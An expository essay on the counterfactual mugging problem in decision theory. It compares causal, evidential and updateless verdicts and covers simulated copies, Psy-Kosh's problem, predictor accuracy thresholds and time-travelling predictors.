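# Counterfactual mugging when the predictor is a time traveller or a past self

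## The original problem and the rules for deciding it

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given goals and beliefs ought to choose. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid the $100 on tails. The question is whether to pay once the coin has landed tails, when paying costs you $100 and can no longer gain you anything. People who work on the problem disagree because they are divided on whether a rational agent should judge each act by what it will bring about, given everything the agent now knows, or judge whole plans by how good they looked beforehand.

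The usual statement of the problem does not specify how the predictor knows what you would do. It might simulate you, but it might also have seen the future, have travelled back from it, or be your earlier self. Each of these alternatives changes what you can infer from the predictor's request and what paying could bring about.

### Nesov's problem

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, gave the problem its name and its usual form. The predictor, Omega, is a stock character in the forum's puzzles. It tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it has therefore decided to ask you for $100. Your answer will change nothing else in reality. Omega adds that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have agreed to pay on tails. You know that Omega is honest, uses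 no tricks of wording, and can work out what you would do if it asked, even when it never asks.

Nesov adds three stipulations, each of which removes an easy reason to pay. First, you learn of the game only after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to precommit by fixing your later choice or attaching a penalty to it. With notice, you could have signed a contract with a third party under which refusing Omega costs you $1,000, which would make paying cheaper than refusing. Second, you will never see Omega again, so a reputation for paying has no value. Third, the coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in the overwhelming majority of branches of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Without this stipulation, a payer who believed that interpretation might take comfort in another version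 of her collecting $10,000 in a heads branch. With it, almost no version of her collects.

Before the toss, a plan to pay on tails is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a plan to refuse is worth $0. After the toss has come up tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth $0. The same person, wanting the same things, ranks the two options in opposite orders according to whether she has seen the coin.

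A comment under Nesov's post traces the problem's structure, which is older than its name, to Josh von Korff, a physics student whose version the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported in 2007. Von Korff imagined a traveller in ancient Greece who meets either a beggar or a god on the road each day. She may give the beggar a penny. The god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given the penny had she met a beggar instead. Von Korff proposed that she should plan all her future decisions to do best by her present expectations and then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. Unlike in Nesov's version, his traveller will be on the road again the next day, so a habit of giving can benefit her later.

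The same structure can arise without a rich stranger who sets odd rules. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* (2023) describes a card game devised by Scott Garrabrant. A player draws a card that is either high or low and may show it if she likes. A second player, who predicts her behaviour almost perfectly, then estimates the chance that the card is high, and the first player loses money when that estimate is high. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she is someone who shows low cards, the second player can infer that a card she keeps hidden is high. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Keeping a low card hidden corresponds to paying the $100, because the player accepts a small loss in the case that has occurred to do better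 in the case that has not.

### Three decision theories

Under causal decision theory, you choose the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act you would be happiest to learn you had done. Under updateless decision theory, you follow the policy (a full plan for every situation you might face) that looked best before you learned your present evidence.

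MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the differences as three formulas. In the slightly simplified versions below, U is the agent's utility (how much it values the outcome), E is an average weighted by probability, D is the act, O is what the agent has observed, and R is the decision rule that produces the act. The word "do" marks an intervention, which means imagining that the act or the rule is set by hand and that only its effects change with it. The last two columns apply each formula to Nesov's payoffs once the coin has landed tails.

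| Rule | Quantity to maximise | Paying | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | E[U, given do(D = d) and O = o] | −$100 | $0 |
| Evidential | E[U, given D = d and O = o] | −$100 | $0 |
| Updateless | E[U, given do(R = r)] | $4,950 | $0 |

A causal reasoner refuses to pay because the only effect of paying is that she loses $100. An evidential reasoner also counts what her act would reveal, which in many puzzles leads her to a different choice. Here she refuses too, because she already knows that the coin landed tails, and paying would tell her only that she is $100 poorer. The updateless formula leaves out O, the agent's observation. MacDermott and colleagues define "updatelessness" as this omission, and they give the formula for functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory. An agent who follows the formula rates the rule "pay on tails" by its average payoff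 over both sides of the coin.

Updateless decision theory grew out of Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which has counterfactual mugging as its first example. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that receives all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. The algorithm compares the consequences of each possible output across every program that calls or predicts it, including programs that its input rules out. In this framework, the mugging is a short program that starts the agent with $100. On tails, the program runs the agent and subtracts $100 if the agent gives. On heads, it runs the predictor and adds $10,000 if the predictor finds that the agent would give on tails. An agent that gives therefore ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses ends with $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950.

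Dai's updateless verdict in favor of paying holds even if the predictor is only slightly better than guesswork. Choosing to pay must make a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely. For the stakes above, half of $10,000 times the increase in probability must exceed half of $100, so the increase must be more than one percentage point.

### Newcomb's problem and two relatives

Newcomb's problem is the oldest puzzle in this family, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box. (In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, to which Nesov's post refers, the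 predictor is Omega, which has been right 100 times out of 100.) A causal reasoner takes both boxes, since nothing she does now can change what is in them. An evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Updateless reasoners also take one box. Isaacs and Levinstein, who think evidential decision theory is mistaken, point out in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) that functional decision theory and a rival called cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box.

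Gary Drescher's 2006 version makes both boxes transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 behind when you see both boxes full. Once she sees that both are full, the evidential reasoner takes both, as the causal reasoner does, because her choice no longer gives her any evidence about a million she can already see. An updateless reasoner still leaves the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this difference to updatelessness alone, because a causal reasoner who ignored her observation in the same way would also leave the $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds it plainly wrong to leave the money. Taking both boxes guarantees you $1,000 more than taking one, and he doesn't think one-boxers chose well just because they mostly end up rich.

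Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, replaces the boxes with a rescue. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her once you get there. She cannot enforce the payment, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the fare is $1,000 and death is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once safe in the city, a causal reasoner sees nothing to gain from paying, and an evidential reasoner would be sorry to learn that she was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the case is precisely equivalent to the transparent boxes, because in both a predictor confers a benefit worth $1,000,000 on those it expects to give up $1,000 after receiving it. Many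 people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a reason to distrust intuition about either case.

Counterfactual mugging differs from all three because the benefit of paying goes to another possible self. The hitchhiker who pays is alive to do so, and the one-boxer has her million. The LessWrong wiki calls such cases "all-upside", since the updateless policy does better in the situation the agent is in, and calls the mugging "mixed-upside". A person can consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega. This distinction matters when a predictor learns of your act by seeing it happen, because the reward may then be in the same history as the payment.

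### Whether to pay

One argument for paying starts from the case where the coin lands heads. A commenter under Nesov's post imagines Omega coming to apologise because it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish that you were the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, when heads and tails are equally likely, you have reason to want to be that sort of person, and being that sort of person means paying when the coin lands tails.

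Yudkowsky and Soares develop this idea more carefully. They discuss the transparent boxes, but their reasoning also applies here. Causal and evidential reasoners who knew about the problem in advance would bind themselves to the choice that they later reject. If binding yourself is rational, they argue, then it is also rational to act predictably as though you had done so, which saves the effort and foresight that binding takes. They add that a causal reasoner, given the opportunity, would rewrite herself to stop following causal decision theory in future problems of this kind. They think this makes causal decision theory a poor candidate for the correct theory.

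Schwarz accepts the premise about binding but denies that it settles what to choose. Nobody disputes that you should commit in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if you can. But committing turns your later self into an automaton carrying out a plan, whereas someone who faces the boxes uncommitted still has a decision to make, with her own information and aims. Nesov's agent is uncommitted by stipulation. One can reply that an agent carries a rule of choice from one moment to the next, and can judge it by how well it does across all the situations where she will use it. The two sides dispute whether that judgement has any authority over a particular choice. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay sympathetic to the payers, says only that an act with certain bad consequences might be rational as part of a plan worth adopting. It suggests giving up dominance, roughly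 the principle that you should never choose an option that does worse whatever the facts are.

An everyday parallel in the comments under Nesov's post supports the same answer. A prize company comes to your house with its last two lottery tickets, one of which wins $10,000, and sells them at $100 each. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money and picks the loser. Most people would feel they owe Bob the $100, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. Other commenters found the parallel loose, and they were right. You have a friendship with Bob to keep up, and you may want him to do the same again. Also, nothing in the story makes Bob's decision to give you a winning ticket depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing one.

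The case for refusing is simpler. The coin has landed tails, so nothing you do can get you the $10,000. The $4,950 is an average over two cases, and you know that one of them did not occur, so relying on that average ignores something you know. Acting as though you had committed in advance gets you the million in Newcomb's problem, but in the mugging it only loses you $100. Nesov raises this doubt himself, asking whether giving up money for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning.

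The loss from paying is harder to dismiss when the stakes are higher. One commenter had Omega ask for the murder of fifteen people, with a correspondingly large benefit if the coin landed heads. If the argument for paying depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, it also applies here. Another commenter objected that anyone who seems to face such an offer has more likely gone mad than met Omega. That may be true, but it doesn't settle what a sane person in that position should do. A defender of paying has to either accept that the person should commit the murders or explain why the average payoff before the toss should decide the choice when the stakes are small but not when they are large.

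It is also unclear how far back "before" goes. *Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that may arise, but Nesov's agent had never heard of Omega's game. We can ask what she would have planned had she thought of it, but we must then specify how much she would have known. In a variant on the wiki, Omega replaces the coin with whether the 10,000th digit of pi is odd or even. An agent who hasn't worked out the digit can treat it like a coin toss, but one who has can find an earlier standpoint from which both answers were possible only by pretending not to know the arithmetic. Nesov's deterministic coin raises the same difficulty less obviously, since someone who knew enough physics would have been certain of tails all along.

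### When payers do better on both sides

The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma is a variant built to remove the refuser's advantage. According to the wiki, Chris Leong and the LessWrong user Cousin_it devised it independently. Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it fell, and asks you for $100 either way. It then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed on the other side. However the coin lands, someone who pays on both sides ends with $9,900, and someone who refuses on both sides ends with nothing.

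Yet the reasoning behind refusal seems to apply unchanged. If you see tails, your $100 can earn a reward only on heads, which did not happen. What you receive on tails depends on what you would have done on heads, which you are not now deciding. Anyone who reasons this way whether the coin lands heads or tails gives up $9,900 for certain. If refusal rests on a rule of disregarding every case that your evidence has ruled out, that rule looks expensive even to someone who cares only about the money she will actually have.

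It is less clear how much this helps the case for paying in the original problem. A selfish agent may notice that her reasoning on heads would mirror her reasoning on tails, so that deciding one case decides the other. She then pays to get $10,000 in the world she inhabits, much as one takes a single box in Newcomb's problem, and she can still refuse Nesov's Omega, from whom she has nothing to gain. Omega could weaken the mirroring by asking for $200 on one side and $100 on the other, since the two choices would then differ. This helps the case for paying somewhat, but it also makes it less certain that a given agent would choose the same way on both sides.

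The refuser can also give a more basic reply, that she does not care about outcomes that did not happen. Decision theory ordinarily takes an agent's aims as given, and it seems coherent to place no value on what happens to a self who never existed. The payer can answer that the timing of this indifference is suspicious, because the agent cared about both heads and tails before the toss and could have predicted that she would stop caring about one of them as soon as she saw the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares count a predictable reversal of this kind against the theory that produces it. They also report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept the reversal and hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. Neither side can refute the other from premises they share, and an agent who lacks the concern both before and after the toss is not inconsistent.

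### The No-mega objection

Another objection is that even if policies matter, it is unclear why you should plan for Omega's in particular. A commenter under Nesov's post describes a second being, No-mega, who is equally trustworthy but offers you no choice. No-mega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have refused to pay had you met Omega and the coin landed tails. *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. It argues that, as with Pascal's wager, a being who rewards greed is just as likely as one who rewards restraint, so there is no reason to cultivate either disposition.

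The commenter makes the objection exact with a magic box. With probability p it holds No-mega, and otherwise it holds Omega, who tosses the coin as usual. You choose your policy before opening the box. Another commenter worked out when paying is the better policy, counting in thousands of dollars:

Paying: p × 0 + (1 − p) × 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5(1 − p)

Refusing: p × 10 + (1 − p) × 0 = 10p

Paying is better when 4.5(1 − p) > 10p, or p < 9/29 (about 0.310). But the 4.5 is based on a payment of $1,000, and Omega asks for only $100. With $100, the condition becomes 4.95(1 − p) > 10p, which raises the threshold to 4.95/14.95, or about 0.331.

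If the two beings are equally likely, refusing is the better policy. It yields $5,000 on average, against $2,475 for paying, because No-mega gives its reward every time and Omega only on heads. Several commenters answered that in the problem as stated Omega has already appeared, so the chance of No-mega no longer counts. An updateless reasoner cannot easily give this answer, because she has already declined to update on seeing tails, and meeting Omega rules out the No-mega cases in the same way that seeing tails rules out heads.

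A better reply, also in the thread, adds a third being that does the opposite of No-mega and gives $10,000 to those who would have paid. Nobody has evidence that such beings are rarer than No-megas. If the two are equally likely, their rewards cancel, and paying has the higher expected value by $4,950 times the chance of meeting Omega. With these payoffs, refusing is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega exceeds the chance of meeting its opposite by more than 0.495 times the chance of meeting Omega. A person should adopt that policy if she has reason to believe this about her world, but the mere possibility of a No-mega is not such a reason.

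## Predictors that simulate or reason about you

When the coin lands heads, Nesov's Omega never asks you for the $100, so it has to find out what you would have done on tails without observing your choice. A predictor with no access to the future can do this because your answer depends on what you are like beforehand. It first examines you, perhaps by scanning your brain or studying your past choices, and builds a model that gives the answers you would give. On heads, it runs the model on the case where the coin landed tails and Omega asks for $100, and it pays you $10,000 if the model's answer is yes. Your character before the toss causes the model's answer and would also have caused your own answer on tails, while nothing you do after the toss affects the prediction.

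The predictor's model of you could be a complete running copy, a chain of reasoning about you, or a table of statistics about people like you. An updateless reasoner cares only how well the prediction follows her policy, but the kind of model matters a great deal to a causal reasoner.

### You may be the copy

Suppose that if the coin lands heads, Omega runs an exact copy of you, shows it a coin lying tails up, and asks it for $100. The copy remembers your life and cannot tell its situation from the one you would be in if the coin had landed tails. So if Omega has just asked you for money, you may be the original, in a world where the coin landed tails, or the copy, in a world where it landed heads. The two outcomes were equally likely, and exactly one person hears the request in each, so it is natural to give each possibility a credence of one half.

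If you are the original, paying costs you $100. If you are the copy, paying causes Omega to give the original $10,000, and the simulated $100 costs nobody anything. If you care about the original's money as much as your own and think you are equally likely to be either, paying has an expected value of $4,950 and refusing $0, the same values the two plans had before the toss. A causal reasoner therefore pays, because she judges her act only by its effects and is no longer sure how the coin landed. She would pay at any credence in being the copy above $100/$10,100, or about 1%.

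This argument first appeared in discussions of Newcomb's problem. Neal (2006) gave an early version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He relied on functionalism about consciousness, the view that anything that works as a mind does is a mind. It implies that an accurate simulation of a person's thinking is conscious. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) includes a calculation in which a causal reasoner who thinks there is a one-half chance of being the simulation values taking one box $499,500 more than taking both.

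Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. Such a predictor might toss a coin, simulate you if it lands one way, and otherwise fill the box at random. You then face the boxes either once or twice, and philosophers disagree about how you should divide your credence between being the simulation and being real. They disagree in the same way about the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake Beauty on Monday and, if a coin landed tails, wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew she would wake either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because one in three of the expected awakenings occurs on heads. Facing the 75% predictor, a halfer has a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation, and a thirder 1/3. Both should take one box, which is better by $249,250 for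 the halfer and by about $332,667 for the thirder.

### When the copy gives you no reason to pay

The argument fails if Omega can make its prediction without creating anything that has experiences. Whoever hears the request is then the original person, the coin has landed tails, and a causal reasoner keeps her $100. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps you should identify with anything that behaves exactly as you do, including a reliable prediction of your choice, even if the predictor runs no literal simulation. This would extend the argument to any reliable predictor, but it is hard to accept because you can see a room and a coin, which seems to show that you are not just a prediction Omega wrote down.

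The argument also fails if the copy can tell that it is a copy. Suppose the simulation flickers slightly. A copy that notices the flicker knows that paying is free and earns the original $10,000, so it pays. The original sees no flicker, infers that the coin landed tails, and refuses. Omega has learned only what you do when you know you are a copy, so it wrongly predicts that the original will pay. Some facts are harder to fake than a coin toss. In the variant where the parity of a digit of pi replaces the coin, Omega has to tell the copy that the digit is odd when it is even, and a copy with enough time to calculate the digit will discover the lie.

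A third difficulty is that a copy that has inherited your selfishness may not care about the person outside the simulation who gets the reward. If it doesn't, paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $0 = −$50, so a causal reasoner refuses. Anyone who thought about this in advance would probably want her copies to care about her, but making them care would be a form of precommitment, and Nesov's agent had no chance to precommit.

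A variant from the forum discussions shows that suspecting you are a copy isn't enough to make a causal reasoner pay. Omega predicts your choice without creating a conscious model, but your penniless friend Bill will make a copy of you if the coin lands heads and have it experience Omega asking for $100. When you hear the request, you again have a credence of one half in being a copy. But this copy has no influence on Omega, so a causal reasoner values paying at −$50. An evidential reasoner pays. She no longer knows that the coin landed tails, and if it landed heads, her choice is excellent evidence of what Omega predicted and so of whether the original gets $10,000. She values paying at $4,950, although she would have refused without Bill.

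In another version, Bill makes no copy. If the coin lands heads, he collects any winnings for you and then comes to you, perfectly disguised as Omega, to ask for $100. If you pay, he returns the $100 along with the winnings. The evidential reasoner pays here too, for the same reason. The causal reasoner refuses, assuming Bill would hand over any winnings whether or not she paid, because Omega decided about them before Bill arrived. It is odd that Bill reverses the evidential verdict, since he changes neither Omega's prediction nor the payoffs. If you should pay Omega, it is probably not because you might be talking to Bill.

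Running more copies causes a different problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds that if a predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, a person facing Newcomb's boxes may do best to choose at random. Something similar happens in a constructed version of the mugging where Omega runs three copies on heads and pays the reward if at least two of them agree to pay. If you pay with probability p, and each copy randomises independently, your plan is worth

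0.5 × $10,000 × (3p² − 2p³) − 0.5 × $100 × p.

The best value of p is about 0.998, which earns a few cents more than always paying. But a causal reasoner who expects every other copy to refuse will refuse too, because one payment cannot produce a majority.

Cooper and colleagues call a policy "ratifiable" if an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that looks best in advance is ratifiable for a causal reasoner with thirder-style credences. Other policies can be ratifiable too. Always refusing is ratifiable in the three-copy mugging, and the worst available policy is ratifiable in one of their own examples, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. A causal reasoner who is unsure whether she is a copy can therefore follow the best policy, but her reasoning does not always require it.

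### Psy-Kosh's problem

A good plan can conflict with later evidence even when there are no copies or predictors, as in Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem, named after a LessWrong user. ("Anthropic" reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that you exist as a particular observer.) Ten people raising money for a charity sit in separate rooms. Nine of them are randomly chosen as "deciders" if a coin lands tails, and one if it lands heads. Each decider learns that she is one, but not who else is, and says "yea" or "nay". If all the deciders say yea, the charity gets $1,000 on tails and $100 on heads. If they all say nay, it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

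Before the toss, a plan to say yea is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, and a plan to say nay is worth $700. Now suppose you learn that you are a decider. This is nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so you should be 90% confident of tails. Yea appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than $700. But every decider can reason this way, and if they all do, the charity gets only $550 on average.

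An evidential reasoner who expects the others to choose as she does will say yea. A causal reasoner will say whatever she expects the others to say. If they would say nay, saying yea yields $10 on average and saying nay yields $700. If they would say yea, saying yea yields $910 and saying nay yields $70. The good policy and the bad one are both stable, as in the mugging with three copies.

One proposed solution accepts the 90% figure but divides the credit for each donation among the deciders responsible for it. On tails you are one of nine, so the values become

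Yea: 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

Nay: 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140

These values are in the same ratio as $550 to $700, so the calculation now agrees with the original plan. This diagnosis is plausible because the $910 calculation credited each of nine people with the whole donation. But neither causal nor evidential decision theory, as usually stated, includes a rule for dividing credit.

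In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a Dutch book for a variant of Sleeping Beauty. This is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but that an evidential reasoner will accept whether she is a halfer or a thirder. The argument requires that her act be evidence of what she would do in situations where her information is different but symmetric. If she denies that her choices are linked like this, she avoids the guaranteed loss.

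A series of variants discussed on LessWrong connects Psy-Kosh's problem to the mugging. Omega holds ten copies of you who share a bank account. On tails, nine of them receive a green marble, and on heads only one does. Those with a green marble decide together whether to accept an offer that takes $1 from the account on tails and adds $5 on heads. Before the toss, accepting has an expected value of $2. Once you hold a green marble, the simple calculation gives 0.9 × (−$1) + 0.1 × $5 = −$0.40. As we raise the 90% towards 100%, a green marble comes closer to proving that the coin landed tails. At 100%, nobody receives a green marble on heads, so Omega has to predict what the copies would have decided if they had received one, and the problem becomes counterfactual mugging with stakes of $1 and $5.

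The series gives refusers some reason to reconsider, because it seems arbitrary to accept the offer when you are 99.9% sure of tails but reject it when you are certain. But at every step before certainty, someone on heads holds a green marble and makes a decision, and dividing the credit gives heads and tails equal weight however many copies there are. At 100%, that person no longer exists. If Omega runs a copy in her place, the argument still applies. If Omega only works out what she would have said, a refuser can consistently accept every earlier offer and reject the last one.

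### Prediction without a copy

A predictor can know what you would do without having a copy of you, just as you may know that a friend will turn down a dare. Garrabrant's card game depends on this kind of knowledge. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, Alice holds a card, and Bob gives his estimate, p, of the chance that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by reporting his true belief. He is in another room and cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at reasoning about her.

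If Alice shows low cards, she loses nothing on a low card and $1 on a high one, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can do no better than p = 1/2, and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents and would have saved her 75 cents had the card been high. Bob only has to know her policy, and the game gives Alice no reason to suspect that she is a simulation in his head.

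One LessWrong user constructed a counterfactual mugging without "spoofing", the site's users' term for making a version of you believe that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. Omega seems to need such a deceived version to find out what you would do on tails. In the user's case, the parity of the 10^10th digit of pi replaces the coin. At first nobody has enough computing power to learn anything about the digit, and Omega estimates the probability p that you will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. If it is even, Omega gives you $10 with probability p, and if it is odd, you may pay Omega $1.

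Omega forms this estimate while it is as ignorant of the digit as you are, so it never has to show anyone a false result. Before the digit is known, being certain to pay is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 if Omega correctly estimates p as 1. With a less reliable Omega, paying is still the better policy if it raises Omega's estimate of p by more than 0.1. But once you know the digit is odd, you also know you are not a copy in a world where it is even. A causal or evidential reasoner therefore keeps her dollar, and only an updateless reasoner pays.

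Some defenders of functional decision theory distinguish you from your decision procedure to explain how a prediction can depend on your choice when no copy of you makes it. On their view, the procedure determines both the prediction and the act. You have memories, moods, and tastes that affect, for example, what you would draw if someone handed you a pencil. Your procedure for deciding whether to pay Omega may be much simpler, perhaps only a comparison of the average payoffs of two policies. A predictor who has no idea what you would draw can still make that comparison and reach your answer. Similarly, two people who add the same column of figures will get the same total, although neither total causes the other.

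This explains how a predictor could be reliable about people who decide by a simple rule. It works less well for someone whose answer depends on her mood or the last argument she heard, since the predictor would have to model much more of her. It also doesn't answer the refuser's main argument. You share a procedure with Omega's calculation, but you have still seen tails and will not receive the $10,000. The shared procedure is a reason to pay only if you should choose as though you were setting its output everywhere it operates, which causal decision theorists deny.

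### How accurate the predictor must be

Omega does not need to be perfect for paying to be the better policy. Let C be the payment and R the reward, and suppose the predictor is right with probability a about people who pay on tails and with the same probability about people who refuse. On heads, a payer receives the reward with probability a, while a refuser receives it by mistake with probability 1 − a. Before the toss, the two policies are worth

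Paying: 0.5 × aR − 0.5 × C

Refusing: 0.5 × (1 − a)R

Paying is better when aR − C > (1 − a)R. This simplifies to (2a − 1)R > C, or

a > (1 + C/R)/2.

With a payment of $100 and a reward of $10,000, the predictor must be right more than 50.5% of the time for paying to be worthwhile. If the reward is $200, the threshold rises to 75%, and if the reward is no larger than the payment, you have no reason to pay even if the predictor is perfect. Newcomb's problem has the same form, with the $1,000 in the transparent box as C and the million as R. The formula gives 50.05%, the threshold Neal reports.

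A causal reasoner who may be a copy can reach the same threshold. Suppose that on heads Omega runs a copy with probability s and otherwise decides about the reward by tossing a fair coin. Omega's prediction is then right with probability (1 + s)/2. If you divide your credence only among those who hear the request, your credence is s/(1 + s) that you are the copy and 1/(1 + s) that you are the original. Paying is better when s × $10,000 > $100, so s must exceed 1%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 50.5%.

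These calculations assume that the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers. When the two accuracies differ, paying is the better policy only if they add up to more than 1 + C/R. High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee this. If 99% of people would refuse Omega, a predictor that always expects refusal is right 99% of the time, but its accuracy is 0 for payers and 1 for refusers, which adds up to only 1. Being a payer is pointless with this predictor because it never rewards anyone.

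Accuracy can also come from a source that your choice does not affect. Neal argues that a real predictor could exceed the Newcomb threshold by sorting people into categories and checking how often the members of each take one box. (Near-perfect accuracy, he thinks, would require simulating their thoughts.) His "impersonal" Newcomb problem is a simpler example. Suppose you know that either 80% or 20% of people take one box, and you think these equally likely. The predictor knows which is true. It fills everyone's opaque box in the first case and nobody's in the second. If you regard yourself as typical, then given that you take one box, the probability that most people do is

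(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

From your point of view, the prediction has an 80% chance of matching your choice, even though the predictor has never considered you individually. Neal concludes that you should take both boxes. He compares the case to one where a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, but quitting would not prevent it.

The same problem arises in the mugging if Omega pays on heads whenever most people are payers. Your willingness to pay is evidence that most people would pay, but adopting a policy of paying would not change what Omega does. Cooper and colleagues note that if a predictor relies on your DNA at birth, no later plan can influence the prediction, so a causal reasoner planning in advance would still take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues' updateless formula, which treats the decision rule as something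 set by hand, gives the same result. For a reasoner who uses that formula, the accuracy in the threshold has to measure how much the prediction would change if her policy were different. Omega's record of correct predictions cannot establish this alone, since a predictor that relies on DNA could have an equally good record.

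## A time traveller in a history that cannot change

A predictor that runs a copy of you or reads your DNA works from the causes of your choice. Someone from the future can work from the choice itself, because he watched you make it or read about it afterwards. Suppose that such a visitor travels within a fixed history, where there is one course of events and whatever a traveller does in the past is already part of it. If he hands you money on Monday, there was never an earlier version of Monday on which he stayed at home. (Visits that change history, or that lead into a different one, work differently.)

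The visitor has foreknowledge. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow (2021) counts a belief about future events as foreknowledge if those events cause it. Your confidence that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't qualify, because it comes from past winters. Gallow calls any source of foreknowledge an "oracle", whether a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream, and requires only that its reports are generally accurate and generally caused by the events reported. He assumes that facts about the future are as settled as facts about the past. He thinks that if time branched, it would be less clear in what sense anyone could have foreknowledge.

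Your answer causes the time traveller's prediction, but not Omega's. This makes the time traveller very reliable about what you will do, but it doesn't tell him what you would have done in a situation that never arises.

### What a traveller can have seen

If the coin lands heads in Nesov's problem, nobody asks you for the $100, so you never answer. A time traveller could read every diary and newspaper of the coming century without finding your answer. He therefore cannot know from foresight alone whether to pay you, and he cannot run the original game.

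Schwarz's *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals* points out this limit in a puzzle about betting. A time traveller who has seen the results of today's coin tosses tells you how they will land. Schwarz remarks that the traveller has told you only about the actual future and lacks "middle knowledge", a theological term for knowledge of what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. If you decide not to toss a coin, the traveller's report doesn't settle how it would have landed.

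A reader of Schwarz's post doubted that knowing what happens is so separate from knowing what would have happened. On a common view, what would have happened depends on which possible worlds are most similar to the actual one, so anyone who learns about the actual world also learns something about the others. This is true, and a visitor with a complete record of your brain could probably work out how you would have answered on tails. But he would then be predicting your answer from a model of you, as Omega does, and time travel would only explain how he got better data.

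Forgetting that a prediction applies only to the choice you will actually make can cost you money. *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds*, a forum post, takes an example from Joe Carlsmith in which the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. An oracle tells you whether you will win your next bet. Betting on the Red Sox seems better whatever the oracle says, because you would win $2 instead of $1 or lose $1 instead of $2. Yet betting on the Red Sox loses 70 cents on average, and betting on the Yankees gains 70 cents. The mistake is to apply the oracle's prediction to both bets. If you are going to bet on the Yankees and win, then the Yankees win, and a bet on the Red Sox would have lost.

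### What is left of the mugging

The visitor could try to repair the game by asking for $100 however the coin lands. Suppose that he tells you truthfully which side came up, and that on heads he also gives you $10,000 if he has seen you pay. He can now see everything he needs to see, but you no longer have a reason to pay on tails. Someone who pays on both sides averages

0.5 × $9,900 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,900,

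while someone who pays only on heads averages $4,950. The visitor has seen how you answer on heads, and that is all he rewards. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma also has a request on both sides, but there the reward depends on the answer you would have given on the other side, which he again has no way of seeing.

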